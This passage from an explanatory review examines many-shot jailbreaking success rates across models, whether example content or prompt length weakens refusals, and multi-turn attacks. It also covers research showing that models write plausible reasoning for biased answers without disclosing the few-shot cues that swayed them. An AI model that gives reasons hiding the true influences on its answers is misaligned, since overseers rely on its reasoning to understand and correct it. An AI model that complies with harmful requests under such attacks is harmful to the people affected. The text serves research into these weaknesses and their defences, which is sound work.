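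Other groups have since tried many-shot jailbreaking on other models. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) compared it with a different long-prompt attack. Many-shot jailbreaking had success rates of 12.5%, 22.5%, 45% and 50% on four models. The lowest rate was for a Mistral model, while the paper calls the attack highly effective on Google's Gemini Flash. These results are useful as independent confirmation because the researchers had no part in developing many-shot jailbreaking. But they wanted to outperform the attack, so they had little reason to look for its most effective version, and the rates may understate what it could do.

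The largest recent set of figures comes from *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, in which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the attack succeeded before adding their defence. On HarmBench, it succeeded 63.5% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B and 39.5% against Qwen2.5 7B, two small open models. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 10.2% and 10.5%. The rates on AdvBench were similar, at 74.8% and 43.5% for the open models and 10.1% and 10.2% for the closed ones.

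### How many examples lie behind these rates

According to the paper's main table, the prompts contained 32 examples. A later passage on longer prompts gives two of the same HarmBench figures for different numbers of examples.

| Model | Main table, labelled as 32 examples | Passage on 32 to 256 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 63.5% at 64 examples, its highest rate |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 22.0%, rising steadily to 39.5% |
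| GPT-4o | 10.2% | not included |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | not included |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not included | 10.7% at 256 examples |
| DeepSeek-V3 | not included | 12.1% at 256 examples |

Llama's two entries could both be right if its rate was the same at 32 and 64 examples. Qwen's can't both be right because, according to the passage on longer prompts, its rate was 22.0% at 32 examples and reached 39.5% only at the upper end of the range. The main table may be mislabelled and give each model's highest rate at any length.

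For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, there is no second figure to check against, and the number of examples affects what the result means. A rate of 10% after 256 examples would mean that these models resist the attack well, but the same rate after 32 wouldn't show what happens with more. GPT-4's rate rose from 1% at 5 examples to 81% at 20, so a low rate at 32 could still rise sharply.

A table of prompt lengths elsewhere in the paper weakly suggests that GPT-4o was tested with fewer than 256 examples. Its inputs averaged 2,649 tokens, including the text of the defence. That is about 80 tokens per example if there were 32 examples, but only about 10 if there were 256, which is too short for a question and an answer. However, the average may also cover other attacks that Chen and colleagues tested. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 are less ambiguous because the paper clearly reports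 them for 256 examples.

### What a rate of 10% means

It is also unclear how much of the 10% is due to the examples, because the main table has no row for requests without them. In tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11% of the HarmBench requests even without examples. If GPT-4o started from a similar level, the examples may have had no effect on its HarmBench rate. On AdvBench, however, GPT-4 started from 0%, so GPT-4o's 10.1% looks more like a real effect. Settling this would require the rate without examples for the same model, requests and judge.

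The 2026 paper used LlamaGuard-3, a language model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text, to judge the replies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag some safe replies and miss some unsafe ones. They also chose only examples that LlamaGuard-3 classified as unsafe. A model that merely copied the style of these examples might therefore produce replies that LlamaGuard-3 was likely to flag, which could raise the rates.

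In the row without a defence, the two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, may still have had some protection. The researchers added none, but they reached both models through the companies' services, and OpenAI and Google may have screened the prompts or the replies. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* points out that many-shot prompts are relatively easy for an input filter to detect because they are full of openly harmful text. A low rate for either model could therefore reflect a resistant model, a good filter or both.

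Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest case of a model that remained vulnerable after the attack became public. It came out in July 2024, three months after the paper on Claude 2.0, and gave harmful replies to well over half of the requests on both benchmarks. The attack's success rate peaked at 64 examples, whereas on Claude 2.0 it rose steadily, so more examples do not always make the attack more effective, at least on small models. Weaknesses also last longer in open models than in closed ones. A company can withdraw or repair a model that runs on its own servers, but anyone who has downloaded Llama 3.1 can keep using the original version and control every word of the prompt.

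### Evidence from 2026 models

The main table in the 2026 defence paper covers only models from earlier years, with GPT-4o and the two open models dating from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. More recent work suggests that the basic pattern persists. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested attacks on models that accept other kinds of input besides text. The success rate rose with every increase in the number of harmful examples, for every model and type of input in the study. This supports a general link between the number of examples and compliance, although the success rate can still be low even as it rises.

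Readers looking for figures on current models can check developers' system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. The relevant figure is the success rate of long prompts full of examples. A refusal rate for single requests is not enough, because GPT-4 refused almost every AdvBench request on its own but complied with most of them after 20 examples. A useful system card would report the success rate with no examples and with several larger numbers of them, up to as many as fit in the context window. It would also state whether any filters outside the model were active, so that readers could tell whether a change came from the model or the service around it.

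### Why multi-turn attacks are a different test

Multi-turn attacks, like many-shot jailbreaking, put earlier exchanges before the final request, but they do it through a real conversation with the model. Readers could easily mistake the success rates of multi-turn attacks for measurements of the same weakness.

In a many-shot attack, the attacker writes the whole history in advance, so they can't adjust it to the model's replies as they could in a real conversation. Requests in a real conversation may also become harmful gradually, or seem harmless because of what came before them.

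A multi-turn attack can succeed because the attacker gets more attempts, learns from each refusal and can divide a request into parts that look harmless. None of these changes the number of fabricated exchanges, which is what a many-shot test varies.

Chen and colleagues also tested two multi-turn attacks. Crescendo, from *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, escalates gradually, while X-Teaming uses several AI agents to plan and adapt a conversation together. On HarmBench, success rates against GPT-4o varied widely, at 10.2% for many-shot jailbreaking, 46.0% for Crescendo and 89.3% for X-Teaming. The rates against Llama 3.1 8B were much closer, at 63.5%, 77.0% and 60.0%. GPT-4o was far better than Llama at resisting fabricated examples but worse at resisting X-Teaming, so a multi-turn score can't substitute for a many-shot one.

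In-context learning may account for part of the success of multi-turn attacks. Once a model has complied with a mildly harmful request in a real conversation, its reply stays in the context window under the assistant's tag, where it can act as an example for the next request. A success rate for whole conversations doesn't measure how much in-context learning contributes.

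## Is it the content of the examples or the length of the prompt?

When Anil and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples from 5 to 256, they also lengthened Claude 2.0's prompt from roughly 1,400 tokens to 70,000. Either change could explain why the model refused less often. It may have learned from the compliant answers in the examples that the assistant in this conversation complies. Alternatively, any long input may weaken refusals, in which case the examples matter only because they add length. If the length explanation is right, a filter that looks for harmful examples will miss long prompts filled with other text.

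### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations make different predictions when a researcher keeps a prompt long but changes what is in it.

| What fills the prompt | Learning explanation | Length explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples on a different subject from the request | Refusals weaken only if the model picks up a general habit of complying | Refusals weaken |
| One harmful example, repeated | A smaller effect than with varied examples, since repeats add little evidence | The same effect as varied examples |
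| Harmless questions with answers | Little effect | The same effect as harmful examples |
| Meaningless text | No effect | The same effect as harmful examples |

The prediction about harmless questions is the least certain. A transcript in which the assistant answers every question is weak evidence that it will answer the next one, even if none of the earlier questions was harmful. Meaningless text is a cleaner test of the effect of prompt length because it contains no assistant to imitate.

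### Examples on one subject, requests on another

Anil and colleagues tested the first row of the table on Claude 2.0. They always took the requests from their deception category and changed only the source of the examples. Examples from the discrimination category alone didn't work. A mix of examples from all the categories except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. They saw the same pattern in most of the categories they tried.

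The model seems to have generalised to a new kind of compliance when the examples showed several kinds, but not when they showed only one. That makes sense if it treats the examples as evidence about the assistant. Discriminatory answers alone could come from an assistant that does whatever it is told or from one that is prejudiced, but harmful answers on many subjects are hard to explain except by a general willingness to comply.

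The result is hard to explain by length alone, because the narrow and varied prompts contained the same number of examples. Anil and colleagues did not match the number of tokens, so the lengths may have differed a little, but a small difference is unlikely to determine whether the attack works at all.

The format changes in their insult experiment, such as translating the dialogue, show another kind of generalisation. They changed the curve's intercept (its starting height) but hardly changed its exponent (its rate of decline). The model therefore learned from the examples about as fast in formats that its safety training had probably not covered.

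This second result doesn't help to choose between the explanations. Suppose that the model responds only to length. With n examples of L tokens each, a power law in length has the form C(Ln)^−α, where α is the exponent. If translation makes every example 1.5 times as long, the expression becomes

C(1.5Ln)^−α = 1.5^−α × C(Ln)^−α

The curve shifts by a constant factor and keeps its exponent, which is also what the learning explanation predicts.

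### The same length with different contents

Kim, Lee and colleagues make the broadest case for length in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025). They filled prompts of up to 131,072 tokens with many kinds of text and tested six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They chose 50 harmful requests that models refused when the prompt contained no examples. GPT-4o judged the replies, and in a separate check its judgments matched the correct labels 96% of the time.

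In one experiment, researchers filled 128,000 tokens with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful replies to 88%, 85% and 80% of the requests respectively, so changing the number of examples sixteenfold had little effect. The length of the examples mattered far more when their number stayed at 128. Qwen2.5 7B complied with 2% of requests when the examples took up about 8,000 tokens, 4% at 32,000 and 92% at 128,000.

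These figures support the claim that prompt length matters more than the number of examples. They don't show that content is irrelevant, because 128 long examples contain about as much harmful text as 2,048 short ones. A model that learned from the total amount of harmful text would give the same results.

Kim and colleagues also varied the content directly. The table gives the attack success rate for three of the models with prompts of about 128K tokens.

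| What filled the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful examples | 84.8% | 86.6% | 0% |
| One harmful example, repeated | 79.1% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| Varied harmless examples | 33.1% | 70.8% | 2.0% |
| One harmless example, repeated | 84.5% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Essays | 14.7% | 67.6% | 0% |
| Meaningless text, as questions and answers | 76.0% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
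| Meaningless text, as prose | 95.3% | 18.4% | 5.2% |

Length alone doesn't decide the outcome. If it did, the figures in each column would be about equal, but Llama 3.1 70B's range from 15% to 95%. Sampling error can't explain a spread that wide, since with 50 requests the margin of error around a rate of 85% is about 10 points either way.

The learning explanation fails on the same model, where meaningless prose had the largest effect when it should have had none. It fits the results for Qwen2.5 7B better, since varied harmful examples produced the highest compliance rate and a single repeated example produced almost no compliance, but it doesn't readily explain the 68% rate for essays. Llama 3.1 8B hardly complied whatever the prompt contained.

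Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the primary factor and that the content of the examples has little influence. Their figures support a weaker claim. Some models become much more compliant at 128K tokens, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the text, and the pattern differs from model to model.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, tested with its safety filters off, behaved much as the learning explanation predicts. With 512 varied harmful examples, the attack's success rate rose from 14% to 31%. With 512 copies of a harmless example it fell from 13% to 3%, and with 512 copies of a harmful one from 14% to under 1%. In these tests, a long prompt made refusals less likely only when it contained varied examples of compliance.

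### Why the two studies disagree about variety

Kim and colleagues also built prompts whose examples all covered a single subject and, contrary to Anil and colleagues, found no consistent advantage for varied examples. On Llama 3.1 70B, the success rates of the longest single-subject prompts ranged from 43% for discrimination to 100% for criminal activity, compared with 85% for the varied set.

However, Anil and colleagues made sure that the request fell outside the subjects of the examples, while Kim and colleagues used the same 50 requests with every set of examples. Some of those requests may have matched the examples, so an average over all 50 could hide a failure to transfer to the rest.

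Anil and colleagues generated new examples, while Kim and colleagues took most of theirs from public datasets. Kim and colleagues suggest that harmful examples may work better when the model has not seen anything like them. Developers can use public datasets in safety training, so a model may have learned to refuse after seeing this kind of text.

A comparison with an untuned model supports the same conclusion. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B complied more often after harmful examples and was hardly affected by harmless ones, as the learning explanation predicts. Instruction tuning reversed this pattern, making the model more resistant to harmful examples and less resistant to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking, so the tuned model may have learned to refuse after a long run of harmful examples. That would explain why harmless text raises compliance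 more, and it would mean that the content still matters.

The tuned model seems to learn something from harmful examples. As the number of examples grew, the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer fell steadily, but the success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust negative log-likelihood, which tends to fall in long contexts anyway.

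Results from other work also count against length as the main cause. Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of 63.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, apparently with 64 examples or fewer. Kim and colleagues measured 0% on the same model with 512 examples and an ordinary instruction at the start of the prompt. The two studies used different requests, examples and judges, but length alone can't explain why the shorter prompt was more effective.

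### Two complications in the evidence for length

The results in the table come from prompts that opened with a jailbreak instruction, which told the model that its usual restrictions did not apply. Kim and colleagues report results with the ordinary instruction only for varied harmful examples, so it remains unclear whether harmless or meaningless text would weaken refusals without the jailbreak instruction.

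Under that ordinary instruction, no model's success rate exceeded 10% with up to 256 examples (about 64,000 tokens). At 512 examples, the success rate rose to 92% on Qwen2.5 7B, 78% on Llama 3.1 70B and 22% on Qwen2.5 14B. The other three models stayed below 5%.

The jump came at the very end of the context window, where a model may be failing in more general ways. A model that has lost track of its input may also fail to refuse. GPT-4o was instructed to judge replies mainly by whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so it might have counted a confused reply as harmful. Testing the model on harmless questions in prompts of the same length would show whether it could still answer anything properly.

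Longer prompts did not always weaken refusals. When essays filled the prompt, the attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 70B fell from 91% at about 8,000 tokens to 15% at 128,000. With the jailbreak instructions, many of the curves peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, declined, then rose near the maximum length. A prompt of 1,000 tokens is about two pages, which is too short for a weakness in handling long inputs to explain the first peak.

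### Long inputs without examples of compliance

Another way to test the length explanation is to use a long prompt without compliant examples. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The agents received harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, in which all the tools are simulated, along with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles on a related subject, or descriptions of other tasks.

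With random tokens placed after the task, the four models changed in different ways:

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80%, to about 10% or about 40% at 200,000 tokens |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's limit of 128,000 tokens |

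For Grok 4 Fast, the paper's abstract gives about 10%, while its results section describes a fall by half, which would be 40%. Either way, the change is in the opposite direction to GPT-4.1-nano's.

As prompts grew longer, Grok 4 Fast refused less often but did not complete more harmful tasks. Its score on harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000, and its score on harmful tasks dropped in much the same way. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but its score on harmless tasks also fell from 80% to 40%, so some of the extra refusals may have had nothing to do with safety. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect this too, and they add that filters run by the companies hosting the models could have affected the results.

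One comparison held length constant while changing the type of padding. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by encyclopedia articles, random tokens and other task descriptions. The score measures how much of the task the agent completed, so this ranking could reflect how much each type distracted the agent rather than how much it weakened refusals. Performance also fell faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. The main refusal results are for padding after the task, which is less like a many-shot prompt, where the examples come before the request.

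Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, using harmless book text as padding. In a control condition, the text contained one of 100 harmful requests in full, followed by a neutral question about the material. In the other conditions, the text contained only pieces of the request, and the model had to infer the whole request from them. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe.

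| Padding | Safe replies, request stated in full | Safe replies, request inferred from pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

When the request was explicit, adding 64,000 tokens of harmless text lowered the share of safe replies by only 5 percentage points on average. Much of that drop came from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%, while most of the other models stayed above 90%. Some of the safe replies may have come from models that missed the request. In a parallel test with harmless requests stated in full, GPT-oss-20b found the right request 95% of the time without padding and 75% of the time at 64,000 tokens.

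The drop was larger when models had to infer the request, but 45 of the 58 points came before any padding was added. GPT-oss-20b pieced together harmless requests correctly at least 95% of the time at every length, so difficulty in combining the pieces doesn't explain the drop for that model. More reasoning reduced the effect of padding. On inferred requests, GPT-oss-120b's share of safe replies fell from 72% to 12% between no padding and 64,000 tokens when it reasoned briefly, and from 92% to 63% when it reasoned at length.

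Fu and colleagues show that padding a prompt with long harmless text can weaken refusals, mainly when the harm in a request is hard to recognise. The requests in the many-shot experiments were explicit, and padding had only a small effect on most models' responses to explicit requests. Unless Claude 2.0 was unusually sensitive to padding, that effect is far too small to explain the rise from almost no harmful replies to 61% that Anil and colleagues measured at a similar length.

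### The comparison that would separate them

The content of the examples and the length of the prompt could each explain part of the effect. Results from short prompts support the explanation that the model learns from the examples, since 20 examples, or a few thousand tokens, were enough to make GPT-4 comply with most AdvBench requests. At tens of thousands of tokens, learning and prompt length could both contribute. Near the limit of the context window, a general breakdown in the model's performance may add to these effects or hide them.

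To separate the two, a researcher would have to change the number of examples and the length of the prompt independently. Let p(n, T) be the success rate with n harmful examples in a prompt of T tokens. The difference between the shortest and longest prompts on Claude 2.0 then splits into two parts:

p(256, 70,000) − p(5, 1,400) = [p(256, 70,000) − p(5, 70,000)] + [p(5, 70,000) − p(5, 1,400)]

The first bracket is the effect of the examples at a fixed length, and the second is the effect of length with a fixed set of examples. Both depend on p(5, 70,000), the success rate for five examples in a prompt padded to full length with neutral text. If that rate is near zero, the examples caused the increase in success, whereas a rate near 60% means the length did.

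The test would need several kinds of neutral text, because the results for essays and meaningless prose suggest that the choice could affect the answer. It would also need an ordinary instruction, lengths well below the limit of the context window, and harmless questions to check that the model still works.

A closer test of content would keep the example questions and replace each compliant answer with a refusal of the same length. The subject, format and number of tokens would match, so only the assistant's behaviour would differ. If the model learns from the examples, it should keep refusing after 256 refusals, but if the effect comes from prompt length, it should comply as often as it does after 256 compliant answers.

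## Can examples change how a model reasons?

When a model labels a film review with one word, a reader can't tell how it chose the label. Even when a model writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning often shows no sign of a pattern in the examples that led the model to a wrong answer. Examples can change a model's final answer, its written reasoning and its internal computation, and each of these changes needs separate evidence.

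### Worked steps as examples

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write intermediate steps before it answers. One way to do this is to include worked steps in the examples. An ordinary example might ask what 12 pens cost at three for £2 and give the answer, £8. A chain-of-thought example would add that 12 pens make four groups of three, and that four times £2 is £8. After a few examples like this, the model usually writes its own steps for the final question. The instruction "Let's think step by step" can produce similar steps without any examples.

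The steps give the examples a second route to the answer. Let D be the examples, x the final question, z the written reasoning and y the final answer. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, split the probability of a reply into two factors:

P(y, z | x, D) = P(z | x, D) × P(y | x, z, D)

D appears in both probabilities. Examples might lead the model to write different steps, which then support a different answer, or they might change the answer without changing the steps. The formula doesn't describe the internal computation that produces these probabilities, so researchers have to examine that computation by other means.

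### Examples in which the answer is always (A)

Turpin and colleagues first clearly showed that examples can bias a model's reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They built few-shot prompts from multiple-choice questions whose correct option was always (A), then asked a new question. The examples can all be accurate, and the new question need not contain any hint that the answer is (A). Chua, Rees and colleagues, including Turpin, report in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) that the models wrote reasoning that justified (A) without mentioning the pattern. In some settings, models gave a biased answer when they reasoned first but not when they answered immediately.

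Chua and colleagues tried the same pattern on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but its effect was too small to measure. Three other arrangements of examples had a large effect. For each, the researchers knew in advance which wrong answer the prompt favoured, and they compared how often the model chose it with and without the biasing feature. They also read a sample of the biased replies to see whether any mentioned that feature.

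| Biasing feature | Favoured wrong answer, without the feature | Favoured wrong answer, with it | Biased replies that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A black square beside every correct answer in the examples, and beside a wrong option in the final question | 12.5% | 64.2% | 0 of 55 |
| A mislabelled example that repeats the final question | 12.5% | 48.0% | 0 of 46 |
| Bets whose results always match the odds, except in the final question | 13.2% | 47.6% | 0 of 15 |

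The bets are closest to the always-(A) design. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, which depends on the odds and not on whether the bet won. In the examples, every good bet wins and every bad one loses, so judging by the odds and judging by the outcome give the same answers. In the final bet, the outcome goes against the odds, so the model's answer shows which rule it followed.

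With the black squares, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 61.7% to 28.2%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the unbiased prompts contained no examples, but ordinary examples seem unlikely to push a model towards one particular wrong option. The counts in the last column are small, so finding no mention in 55 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and finding none in 15 with a rate of up to about 18%. Even at those rates, most of the biased replies would have given a reader no warning.

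### How a wrong answer gets a plausible justification

One test question is about what is most likely to produce stronger economic growth over time. The correct answer is (D), investment tax credits. Option (C) is a falling stock of capital goods (machinery, buildings and other things firms use to produce goods). The prompt also contained a mislabelled example that favoured (C), and Chua and colleagues print two replies in which GPT-3.5 chose (C).

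In one reply, the model writes that a falling stock can indicate a decline in investment and is unlikely to produce growth, while tax credits can lead to growth. It then answers (C), even though its reasoning supports the correct option. The mislabelled example therefore seems to have affected the second factor in the formula, the choice of an answer once the reasoning is complete.

In the other reply, the reasoning has changed too. The model writes that a falling stock of capital goods can mean businesses are investing in newer and more efficient technology, which raises productivity, and that tax credits are less likely to help. It then answers (C). The argument is poor, since a firm that buys new machines adds to its stock of capital goods, but it is coherent and leads to the model's answer. A reader who didn't know some economics might well accept it.

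The researchers reviewed 363 of GPT-3.5's replies to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and classed 27.2% as biased but coherent and 24.1% as biased and incoherent. These figures cover several kinds of bias, including some that don't involve examples. A person checking the logic of the replies would have caught fewer than half of the biased ones.

It is debatable whether such reasoning is unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint that influenced it. In the second reply, the mislabelled example led the model to the argument about new technology, but that argument may still have led it to (C). Chua and colleagues use a stricter standard, calling an explanation faithful if it lets a reader predict what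 the model would do with other inputs. The second reply fails that standard because nothing in it would lead a reader to expect a different answer without the mislabelled example.

### What the layers predict after wrong labels

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context, and normally only the final version of the list determines the next token. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Researchers can read the numbers at each layer and switch off individual components to see how the output changes.

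*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) used both methods to study how models process false examples. It tested 11 open models on 14 text-classification datasets, with up to 40 examples per prompt. Some prompts had only correct labels, while others had consistently swapped labels, as in the flipped-label experiments. Here, though, an answer counted as correct only if it was true. With 40 swapped examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than with correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the specific false label that the examples would predict, so confusion alone doesn't explain the drop.

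To find out what the model predicted partway through, the researchers applied its final decoding step to the numbers from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same after correct and swapped examples. In GPT-J it diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets, and after that point false examples made the predictions steadily worse. Switching off the later components confirmed the pattern:

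| What the researchers switched off in GPT-J | Accuracy, swapped labels | Accuracy, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Everything after layer 16 | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Only the attention heads after layer 16 | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Only the other components (MLPs) after layer 16 | 38.0% | 65.8% |

The late attention heads account for nearly all of the improvement, and some of them copy the false labels. In a toy task where the examples label vegetables as "sport", one head attends to the label "sport" after earlier vegetables, such as tomato and kale, when it reaches the word "beet". Halawi and colleagues call these false induction heads. They switched off the five in GPT-J that did this most strongly, about 1% of all its heads. The gap between the model's accuracy after correct examples and after false ones shrank by 38.9% on average across the 14 datasets, with only a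 small loss of accuracy after correct examples. Switching off five random heads barely helped. Halawi and colleagues had chosen the five heads using only the toy task, so the same heads evidently copy labels in many kinds of text.

The paper suggests that a model may work out the right answer internally but give a wrong one to match the examples. The results support this only in part. After false examples, GPT-J's intermediate layers were about 10 percentage points more accurate than its final output, but still well below the 64% they reached after correct examples. In GPT-NeoX, a larger model, removing the late layers raised accuracy by less than one point. Turning off the five heads left most of the gap, so other parts of the model must contribute.

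The models might also have treated the swapped labels as a new code in which "negative" means good. To check this, the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with the letters A and B in one dataset of film reviews. The intermediate layers did better than chance with the real words but not with the letters, so the ordinary meaning of the labels still affected the computation.

The experiment shows that false examples change late stages of the computation. But these models wrote only a label, so the experiment can't show whether the same attention heads are involved when a model writes a coherent argument for a wrong answer.

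### Do reasoning models disclose the influence of examples?

Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought by default. Much of this training rewards the model for correct final answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ-32B-Preview) and seven models without such training. They added a cue that favoured one option in an MMLU question and kept only cases where the model switched to that option. They then used a judge model to check whether the reasoning gave the cue as a reason for the answer, which required more than repeating the cue.

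Some cues were hints in the question, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a long argument for one option. Others depended on examples. The researchers reused the black squares and the mislabelled example, with a note that some labels might be wrong. The table shows the share of switched answers in which the model disclosed the cue.

| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini | QwQ | Best of the seven other models |
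|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint: professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| Hint: long argument | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| Examples: black squares | 25% | 35% | 17% | 4% |
| Examples: one wrong label | 25% | 49% | 14% | 2% |

The reasoning models disclosed every cue more often than the other models did, but all three reasoning models still did not mention the black squares in most of the cases where the squares changed their answer. They disclosed the professor's opinion most often. Two of the three disclosed the long argument about as rarely as the example-based cues, so the results don't show a clear difference between hints and examples. Chua and Evans suggest that models may have learned in training that some influences are more acceptable to mention, and a professor's opinion is a respectable reason for changing an answer.

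A disclosure rate has to be read together with how often the cue changes the model's answer. The black squares changed DeepSeek-R1's answer on 12.9% of the questions where they marked a different option from its original choice. The model disclosed a quarter of those changes, leaving undisclosed changes on about 10% of the questions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model without reasoning training, the figure is about 42%, because the squares changed its answer far more often and it almost never mentioned them.

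Reasoning models may disclose more of what influenced their answers because of how developers reward them. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't penalise a model for disclosing an influence. Developers trained older models with reward models that score the whole reply, and these may favour a clean argument over one that admits an influence. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of replies that reached the same answer, it usually gave the higher score to the one that didn't disclose the cue. This evidence is indirect, since GPT-4o was standing in for the reward models that companies use. Asking the older models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning made no significant difference to how often they disclosed the cue.

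Yanda Chen and colleagues also tested reasoning models with hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they too found that models used hints without disclosing them in their reasoning. Much of the newer work covers only hints of this kind. For instance, *Lie to Me* (2026) criticises an earlier study of three reasoning models for testing only sycophancy hints, which suggest that the user favours a certain answer.

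Results on hints may not carry over to patterns across examples. A model can quote a hint, but it would have to work out a pattern such as "the answer is always (A)" before reporting it, because the prompt never states the pattern in words. The example-based cues that Chua and Evans used fall between the two. The squares also mark an option in the final question, and the mislabelled example repeats that question with a wrong answer. They did not test always-(A) prompts, so their disclosure rates could overstate how often models disclose patterns that leave no mark on the final question. Their models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and the rates may differ for the reasoning models of 2026.

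### Do examples help reasoning models?

Examples can also make a reasoning model less accurate even when nobody is trying to mislead it. The report on *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and recommends describing the problem without examples. The report gives no figures for this effect, but later tests do.

Wang and colleagues tested five open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each question they retrieved similar problems with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so the examples were relevant and of high quality. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the losses were 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three. The extra length of the prompt may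 have caused some of the drop in accuracy.

The replies suggest two other causes. One is copying, in which a model treats a similar problem as the same problem and reuses its steps word for word. The other is failing to adapt a method. In one question about a row of chairs, no chosen chair could have chosen chairs on both sides, which rules out three in a row. The example had turned an abstract rule into explicit forbidden patterns by listing adjacent pairs. The model should have used that method on the chairs, but it skipped the listing and ruled out any two adjacent chairs, a much stricter condition.

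Wang and colleagues tried to stop a model from copying its answer from the one example in its prompt. They let the model write its reasoning with the example present, then removed the example before the model answered. Accuracy was higher than when the example stayed but lower than with no example at all, so the example had affected both the reasoning and the step from reasoning to answer.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, report the opposite result. With five worked examples, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output rose from 10.0% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME. However, the 10.0% score is suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter model in the same series scored 36.7% without examples, and many of the runs without examples contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. The examples may have helped mainly by getting the models to reason at all.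 The 8-billion-parameter model, whose score without examples is more believable, did worse with examples on four of the six tests, although its drop to 23.3% on the AIME is a difference of only four questions out of 30.

The same experiments give clear evidence that examples change the form of the reasoning. Examples cut the 32-billion-parameter model's average number of reflections, such as "Wait" followed by another check, from 414 per AIME question to fewer than three. On another maths test, the correct solutions clustered around 100 tokens of reasoning, which Ge and colleagues attribute to the models imitating the examples.

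Marking errors can also make examples look useful. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, studied recent instruction-tuned models on school maths problems. Common marking software took the last number in a reply as the answer, so it misjudged some replies that put the answer in a box, as the prompt had asked. Examples raised scores by showing the model a layout that the software could mark correctly. Once the researchers corrected the marking, prompts without examples scored highest. The researchers also corrupted the worked examples, for instance by replacing half the text with "XXX". This did little harm in most settings, so the models seem to have made little use of the reasoning in the examples. Weaker and older models, such as Llama 2 7B, did reason better with examples.

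Written reasoning may make examples less useful because it puts more text between them and the answer. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) tested this by placing the reasoning before the examples, so that the model answered directly after them, and performance improved substantially.

Reasoning models still benefit from examples on some tasks. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment, and its accuracy rose from 76.8% without examples to 91.3% with 30. This contradicts the general warning in DeepSeek's report. The difference between neighbouring levels is partly a matter of convention, which a model can learn more easily from examples than by reasoning. A competition problem already contains everything needed to solve it, so an example adds less and can still mislead.

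## Why does the effect grow with the number of examples?

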